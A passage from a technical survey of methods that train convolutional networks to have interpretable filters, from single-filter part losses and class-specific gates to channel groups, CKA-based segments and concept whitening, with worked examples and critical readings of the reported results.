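p(x|T) = exp(Σ xᵢⱼtᵢⱼ) / Z_T

where Z_T adds up the same exponential over the filter's maps for all training images. The loss is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

Mutual information measures how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is high if each map clearly fits one template, and zero if every map fits all templates equally well.

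Zhang and colleagues show what the loss asks for by rewriting it with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The mutual information equals the uncertainty about the template before seeing the map, H(T), minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The remaining uncertainty has two parts, because one can first ask whether the map fits any positive template and then ask which one:

Loss = −H(T) + H(part present or absent | X) + Σₓ p(present, x) · H(position | x)

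Suppose a map gives the negative template a probability of 0.2 and each of two positions a probability of 0.4. The uncertainty about presence is 0.72 bits. The uncertainty about position is 1 bit, weighted by 0.8, so the total is 1.52 bits. H(T) is constant, so training can only reduce these two uncertainty terms. Reducing uncertainty about presence makes the filter respond to only one category, and reducing uncertainty about position leaves the map with one peak.

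In practice, each map has one target template for each image. Zhang and colleagues assign each filter to the category whose images activate it most on average. For images of that category, the target is the template centered at the strongest activation. For all other images, it is the negative template. Once a map fits its target better than average, training raises activations where the target is positive and lowers them where it is negative, so the activation on the leg in the example gets weaker.

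The formula is better understood as a training device than as an estimate of real information. The setting for p(T) makes all the templates equally likely, which implies that on a 14 by 14 map the part is missing from only 1 image in 197. But in a network for 30 kinds of animal, most images don't contain the animal that a given filter represents.

### Results against ordinary networks

Zhang and colleagues applied the loss and the mask to the last convolutional layer of four classifiers and to an extra layer added on top. They left out residual networks, where skip connections add the input of a block of layers to its output, channel by channel. They reasoned that these connections usually mix the patterns of several filters in a single feature map, so purifying one filter would not purify the map.

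The table compares ordinary and modified networks on photographs of six kinds of animal from the Pascal VOC Part dataset, in which people have outlined the body parts. Part interpretability is the share of images in which a filter's strongest responses overlap its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2, a stricter threshold than Network Dissection's 0.04. Location instability measures how much the distance between a filter's peak response and a landmark, such as the head, varies across images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Each cell lists the ordinary network first.

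| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy, one animal against the rest (%) | Accuracy, six animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.4 → 93.9 | not tested |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.8 → 94.2 | 81.9 → 88.0 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.7 → 95.5 | 78.2 → 86.1 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.7 → 95.4 | 89.7 → 91.6 |

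Accuracy fell when a network had to recognise one animal, and VGG-16's error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. With six animals, accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with a clear meaning early in training made later learning easier. But the modified networks also had an extra layer, and the accuracy comparison doesn't separate its effect.

The extra layer and the mask also account for some of the gains in interpretability. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, a longer account of the same method, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added an ordinary layer to the baselines. On photographs of birds, this alone reduced VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097, about two thirds of the way to the full method's 0.076. On the six animals, networks trained with the mask but without the filter loss had almost the same instability in the top layer as networks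 trained with both, for example 0.089 against 0.088 for AlexNet. The loss mattered more in the layer below. On a collection of 30 animals, the mask reduced VGG-16's instability in that layer from 0.142 to 0.136, and adding the loss reduced it to 0.118.

Part interpretability is harder to compare fairly because Zhang and colleagues calculated it after applying the mask. The mask leaves one compact patch of activation in each map, which overlaps a single body part better than scattered activations do. The 2019 paper also gives a more useful figure, the share of a filter's activation that falls inside the mask before the network applies it. The loss raised this share from 37% to 57% in VGG-16 and from 22% to 41% in VGG-S. So the loss does change the filters, but roughly half of their activation still lies outside the place where the part is supposed to be and is removed by the mask.

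Individual filters became better detectors, with average accuracy rising from 72% to 82% when Zhang and colleagues used the peak of a single VGG-16 filter to tell birds from random images. They also named the filters by hand and found that, although each filter may represent only one part, many filters represented the same part. In the network for horses, 75% of the filters represented the torso. In the one for cats, 56% represented the eyes and 33% the nose and mouth.

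### The Class-Specific Gate

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) assigns filters to whole classes instead of parts. Its Class-Specific Gate is a matrix G with one row for each of C classes and one column for each of the K filters in the last convolutional layer. Each entry is between 0 and 1 and describes how strongly a filter belongs to a class.

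Training alternates between two paths. In the gated path, the network multiplies each feature map by the filter's entry in the row for the image's true class. Suppose there are three filters, the cat row is (1, 0, 0.6) and the dog row is (0, 1, 1). If a cat image produces average activations of 5, 1 and 3, the classifier receives 5, 0 and 1.8. In the standard path, it receives all three activations unchanged. Both paths use the same filters and classifier, and their outputs match most easily if the second filter does not respond to cats.

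Liang and colleagues used the gated path in one of every three passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They alternated because the gate blocks most channels, so its training signal would be outweighed if both paths trained at once. They discarded the gate after training, so the network needs no labels in use.

The objective is

L = CE(standard) + λ₁ · CE(gated) + λ₂ · d(‖G‖₁, g)

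CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and ‖G‖₁ is the sum of all entries in the matrix. The function d is zero until this sum exceeds a bound g, then grows. Without the bound, the network could set every entry to 1 and block nothing. After each update, the method also rescales each column so that its largest entry is 1. Every filter therefore belongs fully to at least one class, and the sum can't fall below K. In the example the sum is 3.6. A bound of 3 would push the third filter's entry for cats toward 0, while a bound of 4 would let both classes use the filter.

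To measure the result, Liang and colleagues calculate the mutual information between each filter's average activation, aₖ, and a yes-or-no label for each class. They take the best class for each filter and average over the filters:

MIS = meanₖ max꜀ MI(aₖ ; image belongs to class c)

On CIFAR-10, the gate raised this mutual information score from 0.112 to 0.160, while accuracy was 91.7% without it and 91.9% with it. The maximum possible score is 0.325 (with natural logarithms), which is the information contained in the label for one of ten equally common classes. The filters therefore went from about 34% of the maximum to 49%, a clear improvement but still far from one filter for one class.

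On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8% with the gate, but Liang and colleagues conclude that the gate does not sacrifice accuracy. Their mutual information scores for ImageNet, 0.551 without the gate and 0.626 with it, can't be on the same scale as the others, because the maximum for 1,000 equally common classes is about 0.008. Either they sampled the images differently or there is an error, so those two scores are not good evidence for the method.

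In their most persuasive experiment on CIFAR-10, they deleted every filter whose gate entry for "plane" was above 0.5, and the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised planes after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to them. The gate had evidently gathered the information that the classifier used for planes into a known set of channels, which is what someone editing a network needs.

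### A retest and a successor

In *PICNN*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) replace the gate's entries with probabilities and use them to switch filters on or off at random for each image, so that each class ends up with its own cluster of filters. At first they used the true label to pick the row of probabilities, as Liang and colleagues do, but the loss for the masked path quickly fell to zero because the network could infer the label from which filters were open. They fixed this by drawing the label from the network's prediction in the unmasked path. The Class-Specific Gate allows the same shortcut in principle, although its standard epochs force the network to learn from the images as well.

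Guo and colleagues also retested the gate using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the table, "own filters" are those assigned to a class. For the standard network, they chose these filters at random.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with own filters only | Accuracy without own filters | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.952 | 0.588 | 0.950 | 0.191 |
| Class-Specific Gate | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.659 | 0.132 |
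| PICNN | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.333 | 0.243 |

In this test the gate reduced both accuracy and the mutual information score, whereas Liang and colleagues had found that the score rose and accuracy held. The researchers who ran the retest were promoting a rival method, and they used a different network and different training settings. The gate's benefits probably depend heavily on how it is trained.

PICNN looks much better, but its score of 0.948 may be inflated. If the network's first guess decides which filters stay on during testing, as it does during training, the classifier can recover that guess just from which filters are on. The drop to 0.333 without a class's own filters is stronger evidence. PICNN also loses accuracy as the number of classes grows, from 0.755 to 0.724 with 100 classes and from 0.619 to 0.555 with 200.

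The gate and PICNN both run on residual networks, so skip connections don't rule out assigning channels to classes. Neither method tries to limit a channel to a single part, so neither tests Zhang and colleagues' worry about parts. PICNN did poorly on animal photographs with DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the output of all earlier ones. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because too many simple patterns from early layers reach the last layer.

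### Where exclusive assignment breaks down

The filter loss assumes that no two categories share a part. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that the eyes of dogs and cats appear in different surroundings. But Fong and Vedaldi found a torso filter that served sheep, horses and cows. Under the filter loss, that filter could represent the torso of only one of these animals, and the network would need separate filters for the other two. This uses up channels quickly. A layer with 512 filters has 17 for each of 30 animals, but only about one for every two ImageNet classes. The 2019 paper acknowledges that large numbers of categories are a problem, and the original paper leaves filters for shared parts to future work.

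Liang and colleagues reply that related classes may share filters, since a strict one-class rule "hardly holds" in real networks. Their gate allows sharing in principle, and in 20 gated networks they examined for CIFAR-10, about 6 filters belonged to each class alone and about 4 were shared. However, the CIFAR-10 network with the headline score used the lowest possible bound, g = K, and the sum of its gate entries met that bound, which left no room for sharing. On ImageNet the bound was far looser, but a filter's entries still added up to only about 1.6. The average class therefore had the equivalent of 0.8 filters, which makes the loss of accuracy there unsurprising.

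The templates are also designed for parts that appear only once in an image. If two cats sit side by side, the mask keeps the stronger head response and deletes the other. The experiments avoided this by cropping each photograph to a single animal. Paired parts need two filters, such as one for the left eye and one for the right, and a car's wheels are even harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues treat any pattern that repeats across an object as a texture, and acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for textures. This rules out a zebra's stripes, which are probably the most useful feature for recognizing a zebra.

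The gate avoids the problem of position but takes a class label as its concept. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, illustrate the risk with a toy set of drawings in two classes. Drawings in the first class contain a sun or a dog, and drawings in the second contain neither. A filter that responds to both suns and dogs is perfectly specific to the first class and would get the highest possible mutual information score, even though it is polysemantic. A filter for suns alone would score lower. So would a clean fur detector, because so many animals have fur that detecting it reveals little about any one of them. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of vision transformers, also uses classes as its concepts, and lists as a limitation that they may be too coarse to detect clean features for textures and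 parts.

### Sharing channels between classes

Later methods keep the idea of readable channels and relax the rule that each one has a single owner. In PIP-Net, the channels compete at each position. A softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, runs across the channels, so that ideally one channel gets everything and the rest get nothing. Before the network learns any classes, Nauta and colleagues show it two altered versions of the same image and penalise it if matching patches go to different channels:

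L_A = −(1/HW) Σ log(z′ · z″)

Here H and W are the height and width of the map, and z′ and z″ are the lists of shares for a patch in the two versions. If one channel has the full share in both versions, the dot product is 1 and the penalty is 0. A second term requires every channel to be used in each batch of images, because otherwise every patch could be assigned to the same channel. A wheel channel can now fire at all four wheels and contribute to several kinds of car. A drawback of the competition between channels is that a patch that is both a beak and red has to go to "beak", to "red" or to a channel for red beaks.

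In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) object that PIP-Net's channels still end up connected to very few classes, often only one. The explanation for classifying a dog as a Rottweiler is then just that the Rottweiler channel fired, which is uninformative. They instead use fewer channels than classes. For 200 species of bird, they keep 50 of the 2,048 channels in a ResNet-50 and assign exactly 5 to each species, so each channel is used for 20 species on average. An optimiser chooses the channels and the assignment together. It favours channels that correlate with their classes, avoids channels that resemble each other and never gives two species the same set. They then train the network further with this assignment fixed, and the score for a species is the sum of its 5 channels.

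With 50 channels there are over two million possible sets of 5, so 200 species use only a tiny fraction of them. In one example, the descriptions of a Rottweiler and a Doberman differ only in the channel for the head, a comparison that isn't possible with exclusive channels. But a shared channel doesn't necessarily have one meaning. It could detect a red crown in ten of its 20 species and a long tail in the others. *MonoQPM* later addressed this problem.

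## A group of channels for each concept

QPM keeps few channels and lets many classes share each one. The opposite approach assigns several channels to each concept, so that one group of feature maps represents "beak" and another represents "wheel". Each map in a group then only needs to represent its concept approximately.

### The case for several channels

One filter seldom responds strongly to all pictures of dogs, which may be running, asleep or half hidden behind a sofa. When Fong and Vedaldi scored AlexNet's best single filter for "dog" on each picture, the IoU was 0 for many pictures that contained dogs, often because no activation reached the filter's threshold. They then ranked the nonzero scores and looked at examples from each tenth of the ranking. The learned combination of filters marked most of the dogs sensibly even in low-ranked examples, while the single filter did so only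 near the top.

Several channels can also be checked against one another. Suppose four channels each respond to 90% of images with beaks and mistakenly to 10% of images without. If their mistakes are independent, requiring at least three of the four to respond detects 95% of the images with beaks and wrongly accepts only 0.4% of the others. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that this checking makes the meaning of a group stable, and that small differences between its maps can record variations of the same part. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, suspect that ordinary networks already rely on groups of neurons that share a visual feature, because a neuron that responds to unrelated things is a poor guide to whether a concept is present.

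Both benefits require the filters in a group to differ a little. The training methods below mostly make them more alike, which also makes their errors more alike. Four identical channels would have the same 10% false-alarm rate as one.

### Concept Group Learning

In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) divide the filters of every convolutional layer into equal groups before training. Their method, Concept Group Learning, adds three terms to the training objective, none of which uses concept labels.

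The group loss makes the filters in a group fire in the same image regions. The network first turns each map into a soft mask ψ by rescaling it and applying a sigmoid, which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. The distance between two masks is

D = 2‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖₁ / (‖ψ₁‖₁ + ‖ψ₂‖₁ + ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, D is exactly 1 minus the IoU. For example, masks that cover 100 and 200 positions and share 60 differ at 180 positions, so D is 360/480, or 0.75, and the IoU is 0.25. Comparing every pair of filters would be slow, so each training step uses a random sample of pairs.

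The spatial loss keeps each filter's activity in one compact region:

L_s = Σⱼ ψⱼ ‖j − c‖ / Σⱼ ψⱼ, where c = Σⱼ j·ψⱼ / Σⱼ ψⱼ

Here j is a position on the map and c is the average position of the activity, so the loss is the average distance from that centre. A filter that fires equally at two neighbouring positions has a loss of 0.5. If the two positions are at opposite ends of a row of 14, the loss is 6.5. Unlike the single-filter loss and its mask, this penalty doesn't impose a shape or delete anything, but it still penalises stripes and two cats sitting side by side.

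The last term replaces weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, with a "block norm":

R = Σ ‖w_g‖, summed over all groups g in all layers

where ‖w_g‖ is the square root of the sum of a group's squared weights. Ordinary weight decay adds up the squares, so two groups of size 3 and 4 cost 25, the same as one group of size 5 and an empty one. The block norm charges 7 for the two groups and 5 for the one. Training therefore concentrates the weights in a few groups, which should discourage several groups from all learning "car". The size of ‖w_g‖ also indicates how important a group is.

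Varshneya and colleagues first tested the method on drawings of two coloured shapes. There were 15 possible concepts: three shapes, three colours and nine combinations. The network only had to decide whether a drawing contained a square. With weight decay, its second layer had detectors for 10 of the 15 concepts, but none that detected a shape regardless of its colour. With all three new terms, it had detectors for 14. When the labels described both the shapes and the colours, the network learned the concepts well with or without the new terms.

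For photographs, the total is the number of unique detectors, counted as in Network Dissection and summed over the layers examined. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs.

| Network and training images | Detectors, weight decay | Detectors, block norm only | Detectors, all three terms | Accuracy, weight decay → all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 130 | 173 | 185 | 51.1 → 50.5 |
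| AlexNet with batch normalisation, Places365 | 148 | 157 | 166 | 51.3 → 50.5 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 | 56.3 → 55.1 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 315 | not tested | 332 | 54.9 → 54.9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 259 | not tested | 266 | 71.8 → 70.6 |

The number of detectors rose every time, but in the most impressive case, AlexNet on Places365, the block norm alone accounted for 43 of the 55 extra detectors, so most of that gain came from sparse weights and not from making filters fire together. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 1.2 points, slightly more than the "less than 1 percent" that Varshneya and colleagues report for every case.

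A more basic problem with the count is that it scores channels, not groups. If all the filters in each group detected the same concept, a layer could have no more unique detectors than groups. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 filters, and on Places365 its count rose from 54 to 75. Unless that layer had at least 75 groups, with only about three filters in each, some groups probably contained detectors for several concepts. Varshneya and colleagues also matched whole groups to concepts, but they chose the threshold by hand.

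### The compositional CNN

Shen and colleagues let the network decide which filters belong together. They fix only the number of groups, K, and measure the similarity of two filters by

sᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ + 1

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their feature maps, compared position by position over the training images. The similarity ranges from 0 for opposite maps to 2 for identical ones. The loss is

Loss = −Σₖ (similarity among the filters in group k) / (similarity between the filters in group k and all filters)

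Suppose a layer has four filters. Filters 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do filters 3 and 4, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0. If filters 1 and 2 form one group and filters 3 and 4 form another, the similarities within the first group are 2 and 2 (each filter with itself) and 1.8 and 1.8 (the pair, counted in both directions), which add up to 7.6. The group's four similarities to the other group add up to 4, so the ratio for each group is 7.6/11.6, or 0.66, and the total loss is −1.31. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 would give a loss of −1.03.

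When the network's weights are fixed, finding the best partition is a standard clustering problem called normalised cuts. Each filter is a point, the similarity between two filters is the strength of the link between them, and a good partition cuts only a small share of each group's links. Spectral clustering finds an approximate solution from the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix. Shen and colleagues alternate between this clustering and ordinary training. They fix the groups for one pass through the training images, while the loss makes maps within a group more alike and maps from different groups less alike, and then cluster the filters again. A group can therefore gain or lose filters throughout training.

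For tasks with several categories, they add a loss that compares images by the average activation of each of the K channel groups. The loss makes these K averages similar for images of the same category and dissimilar for images of different categories.

They applied the method to one late layer in each of six networks: two versions each of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. It worked on residual networks, which Zhang and colleagues had left out when they tested the single-filter loss. The datasets were animals from Pascal VOC Part, birds from CUB and two collections of faces. For the animals and birds, they used five groups when the network had to recognise one category, and 16 when it had to recognise six animal categories at once.

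The measure of interpretability was the entropy −Σ P log P, where P is the share of a filter's active area that falls on each labelled region, such as the head or the background. A filter that always fires on the head scores 0, and one that splits its activity equally between head and torso scores 0.69. At equal coverage of the image, the grouped networks had lower entropy than ordinary networks and networks with the single-filter loss. Ordinary networks scored barely better than feature maps shuffled between images.

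This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels are coarse. Birds are divided into only five regions, and the head includes the eyes, beak and neck, so a filter that mixes beaks with eyes gets a perfect score. The coverage measure also favors the method, because a pixel counts as covered only if at least 20% of the layer's filters respond there. Five equal groups of filters can meet this condition across a whole image, but a layer whose filters are split equally among 20 small parts would meet it almost nowhere, however clear those filters were.

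Accuracy in classifying one animal against the rest fell in all six networks, by between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 97.1%, compared with 95.4% under the single-filter loss. With six animals, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.5%, while DenseNet-121's rose from 91.3% to 91.8%. The single-filter loss had raised VGG-16's six-animal accuracy to 91.6%. Shen and colleagues did not try larger numbers of categories because each category would get too few filters.

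### MCPNet and centred kernel alignment

*MCPNet* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2024) cuts the output of four layers into fixed segments, usually of 32 channels each. In ResNet-50, this gives 8 segments in the first of these layers and 64 in the last. The loss is the average similarity between the segments of a layer, so training makes the segments less similar.

The similarity measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to compare layers from different networks. It asks whether two sets of channels agree about which images resemble each other. Let X and Y be the activations of two blocks, with one row per image and one column per channel, after subtracting each column's mean. In its simplest, linear form,

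CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where YᵀX contains the dot product of every channel in one block with every channel in the other, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the blocks are identical and 0 if no channel in one is correlated with any channel in the other.

For example, take four images and three channels that each detect one thing:

| Image | Beak channel | Wheel channel | Sky channel |
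|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each channel has a mean of 1, so subtracting the mean leaves only values of 1 and −1. The dot product of a channel with itself is then 4, and the dot product of any two different channels is 0. Let block A contain the beak and wheel channels, and block B the beak and sky channels. The only nonzero entry of YᵀX is the 4 from the shared beak channel, so the numerator is 16. XᵀX and YᵀY each contain two 4s, so each has a size of √32. The denominator is therefore 32, and the CKA is 0.5. If block B contained two copies of the sky channel instead, the CKA would be 0.

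Plain CKA is too high when there are few images and many activations. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) got values close to 1 from tables of random numbers. An approximation they quote gives a CKA of about 0.96 for two unrelated segments of 32 channels, with a 7 by 7 map per channel, in a batch of 64 images, so training could reduce it very little. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using a corrected estimate, which stays near 0 for unrelated data.

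MCPNet also replaces the usual final classifier. For each segment, it finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, giving larger vectors more weight. This direction is the segment's "concept prototype". An image's score for a prototype is the best match at any position, and MCPNet assigns the image to the class whose average pattern of scores is closest to the image's own. A second loss makes images' patterns similar within a class and different between classes.

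The table compares ordinary networks with MCPNet on AWA2 (50 kinds of animal), Caltech101 (101 kinds of object) and CUB (200 species of bird). Accuracy is in percent.

| Network | AWA2 | Caltech101 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.9 → 93.9 | 94.2 → 93.9 | 77.9 → 80.2 |
| Inception v3 | 95.5 → 94.6 | 96.4 → 95.8 | 79.4 → 78.9 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 96.6 → 95.6 | 96.6 → 96.0 | 84.6 → 83.5 |

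MCPNet's accuracy was lower by about a point or less in eight cases and higher in the ninth. Given five pictures of each animal it had not seen in training, MCPNet classified 73.8% of the remaining pictures correctly, compared with 60.6% for an ordinary network using the same kind of classifier.

The evidence for interpretability is much weaker. The similarity between segments fell, which is expected because training minimises it. Wang and colleagues also show the images that best match each prototype. Without the CKA loss, two prototypes in one layer both picked out edges, and two in another both picked out white birds' heads. With the loss, there were fewer duplicates, but accuracy on Caltech101 fell from 94.2% to 93.9%. However, these images are selected examples, and Wang and colleagues don't score how well each prototype matches a labelled concept.

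### What each method fixes in advance

| | Concept Group Learning | Compositional CNN | MCPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | All convolutional layers | One late layer | Four layers |
| Number of groups | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed by the segment size |
| Size of groups | Fixed and equal | Learned | Fixed and equal |
| Members of each group | Fixed | Learned | Fixed |
| Pressure within groups | Same image region | Similar maps | None |
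| Pressure between groups | None directly | Dissimilar maps | Low CKA |

Fixing each group's members in advance does little harm if training starts from random weights, as in Concept Group Learning, because the filters are still interchangeable. MCPNet starts from a network already trained on ImageNet. Its segments follow the arbitrary order of the channels and split any existing groups, so training has to rearrange those groups. Shen and colleagues also start from a trained network, but they can begin with groups of filters that already behave alike.

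The more important differences are in the last two rows of the table. Concept Group Learning has no term that pushes groups apart, so two groups can still learn the same thing if the block norm does not prevent it. MCPNet has no term that holds a segment together. None of the three methods nests one group inside another, whereas subspaces arranged by a concept hierarchy can place "sparrow" inside "bird".

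### Whether a group holds one concept

Low similarity between blocks does not show that each block has a single, nameable meaning. In the example above, the beak-and-wheel block contains two unrelated concepts, yet its CKA with the sky block is 0. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, CKA also stays the same when the channels within a block are rotated. The random rotation that removed 80% of AlexNet's unique detectors would therefore leave MCPNet's CKA loss unchanged if applied separately within each segment.

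A block may also represent no concept that people can name. Wang and colleagues found several "null" prototypes with no clear meaning, including four of those they show from the last layer of ResNet-50 on AWA2. They suggest that the network needed fewer concepts than it had segments. Such a block can still have a very low CKA with every other block.

The two methods that do hold groups together use location, which causes a different kind of mixing. A beak and its colour occupy the same place, so a filter for beaks and a filter for yellow may end up in the same group on pictures of yellow-beaked birds.

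Successors to MCPNet have mostly addressed other problems. Moon and Shin (2025) find that MCPNet's layers form fragmented or redundant hierarchies, so *MCPNet-CLL* links each prototype to a related one in the next layer. Varshneya and colleagues had tried to keep groups matched between layers, but this drove the filters to zero. *MCPNet++* (2026) uses language models to summarise the concepts, which makes them easier to read but does not make a mixed segment pure.

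In the most direct test, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*) added a version of the compositional CNN's loss to a concept bottleneck model and compared 16 groups of filters with labelled concepts. Their first measure, group coherence, assigns each group the concept that correlates best with its filters on average. It then divides each filter's correlation with that concept by the filter's highest correlation with any concept. A filter that correlates 0.3 with the group's concept and 0.4 with its own best-matching concept scores 0.75. Their second measure, concept coverage, is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group.

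| Dataset | Coherence, ordinary → grouped | Coverage, ordinary → grouped | Class accuracy, ordinary → grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.61 → 0.86 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| AWA2 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.24 → 0.26 | 0.75 → 0.76 |

Grouping clearly helped coherence on birds, but it made little or no difference on the other two datasets. Coverage stayed low on all three. Even on birds, more than half of a concept's relevant filters were outside its main group, so removing that group would probably leave much of the concept behind. Some of this is unavoidable, because AWA2 has labels for 85 attributes and 16 groups are too few for each to have its own.

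Coherence is also a weaker measure of mixing than its name suggests. A filter that correlates 0.50 with its group's concept and 0.49 with an unrelated one gets a perfect score, because the ratio is 1 whenever the filter's highest correlation is with its group's concept. Huang and colleagues warn that concepts that often occur together can also produce high scores. Each of their results comes from a single training run.

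When Huang and colleagues masked the backgrounds of the AWA2 photographs, class accuracy fell by 29% in the grouped model and 40% in the ordinary one. This suggests that the grouped filters relied less on the background, but it does not show that each group represented a single concept. We can also infer little about MCPNet from this experiment, because it did not test fixed segments or a CKA loss.

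### Choosing the size of a group

Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing how many channels to put in each group. Wang and colleagues reduced the segments in ResNet-50 from 32 channels to 8, which quadrupled the number of segments. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on AWA2 and Caltech101. On CUB it rose from 80.2% to 81.2%, perhaps because more segments can capture finer differences between birds.

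The choice has a much larger effect on how concepts are spread. Huang and colleagues varied the number of groups on CUB:

| Number of groups | Coherence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Coverage falls steadily, partly because a smaller group can hold fewer of a concept's filters. Huang and colleagues explain that coherence is easier to achieve in small groups. This fits the result for 64 groups but not the high value for 8 groups. With one run per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

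No single group size is likely to suit every concept. In Fong and Vedaldi's tests, 8 filters were best for marking object parts and 128 for colours. Those figures come from an ordinary network, and one trained to concentrate its concepts might need fewer. But if the proportions are roughly right, equal segments of 32 channels are too large for a beak and too small for "red". This favours groups whose sizes are learned, as in the compositional CNN, although someone still has to choose how many groups to use.

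## Rotating a layer so that concepts lie on its axes

Groups of channels are still limited to the channels that training produced. Concept whitening (Chen et al.) replaces a layer's channels with the same number of weighted mixtures of them, so no single filter has to match "airplane" beforehand. It is enough that airplanes stand out along some direction, because the method rotates the axes until one of them points that way.

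An ordinary concept vector also gives a direction, without changing the network. Chen and colleagues object that directions in an ordinary layer may be a poor guide to its concepts. Even after the layer's mean is subtracted, its activations may form a long, thin cloud. Two concepts in the same half of the cloud then have nearly parallel vectors, even if they are clearly separated. Batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each channel separately, does not fix this because it leaves the channels correlated.

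### Removing the correlations

Let z be the d activations at one position and μ their average over the data. Whitening subtracts the average and multiplies the result by a matrix W:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, with the variance of each channel on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of channels elsewhere. After whitening, it becomes WΣWᵀ = I, the identity matrix, so every new channel has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.

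Chen and colleagues use a form called ZCA:

W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ

The columns of D are the eigenvectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation. Λ holds the variance along each direction. Read from right to left, the formula rotates the data so that these directions become the axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the data back.

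This is only one of many possible choices for W. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QᵀQ = I, so that it rotates or reflects the space without changing any length or angle. Then

(QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

so QᵀW whitens the data just as well as W does. Earlier researchers had whitened layers to speed up training and had no use for this freedom. Concept whitening uses it to decide where the concepts go.

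### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two channels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8. Images of one concept have an average activation of (2, 1), and images of another have (1, 2). The dot product of these two vectors is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8.

The data vary most along the diagonal (1, 1), with a variance of 1.8, and least along (−1, 1), with a variance of 0.2. Whitening shrinks the data along the first diagonal, where the two concepts are alike, and stretches the data along the second, where they differ.

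| Step | First concept | Second concept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| Measured along the diagonals and rescaled | (1.58, −1.58) | (1.58, 1.58) | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (2.24, 0) | (0, 2.24) | 0 |

After the rotation, each concept lies on its own axis. ZCA's last step is also a rotation, which happens to be exactly the one required in this symmetrical example but usually isn't in a real layer.

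The numbers in this example are also more favorable than real ones. Whitening removes correlations between channels over all the data, but this does not guarantee that any two concepts become perpendicular. If the second concept's average were (1, 1), whitening would reduce the cosine only from 0.95 to 0.71. No rotation could then put each concept on its own axis, because the axes have to stay perpendicular.

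### Finding the rotation

The method needs a set of example images for each concept. The column qⱼ of Q is the axis assigned to concept j, and the objective is to make each concept's images score as high as possible on its own axis:

maximise Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the images of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I

An ordinary gradient step would change the lengths of the columns and the angles between them, which would break the constraint. Chen and colleagues instead update Q with the Cayley transform:

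Q ← (I + ½ηA)⁻¹ (I − ½ηA) Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

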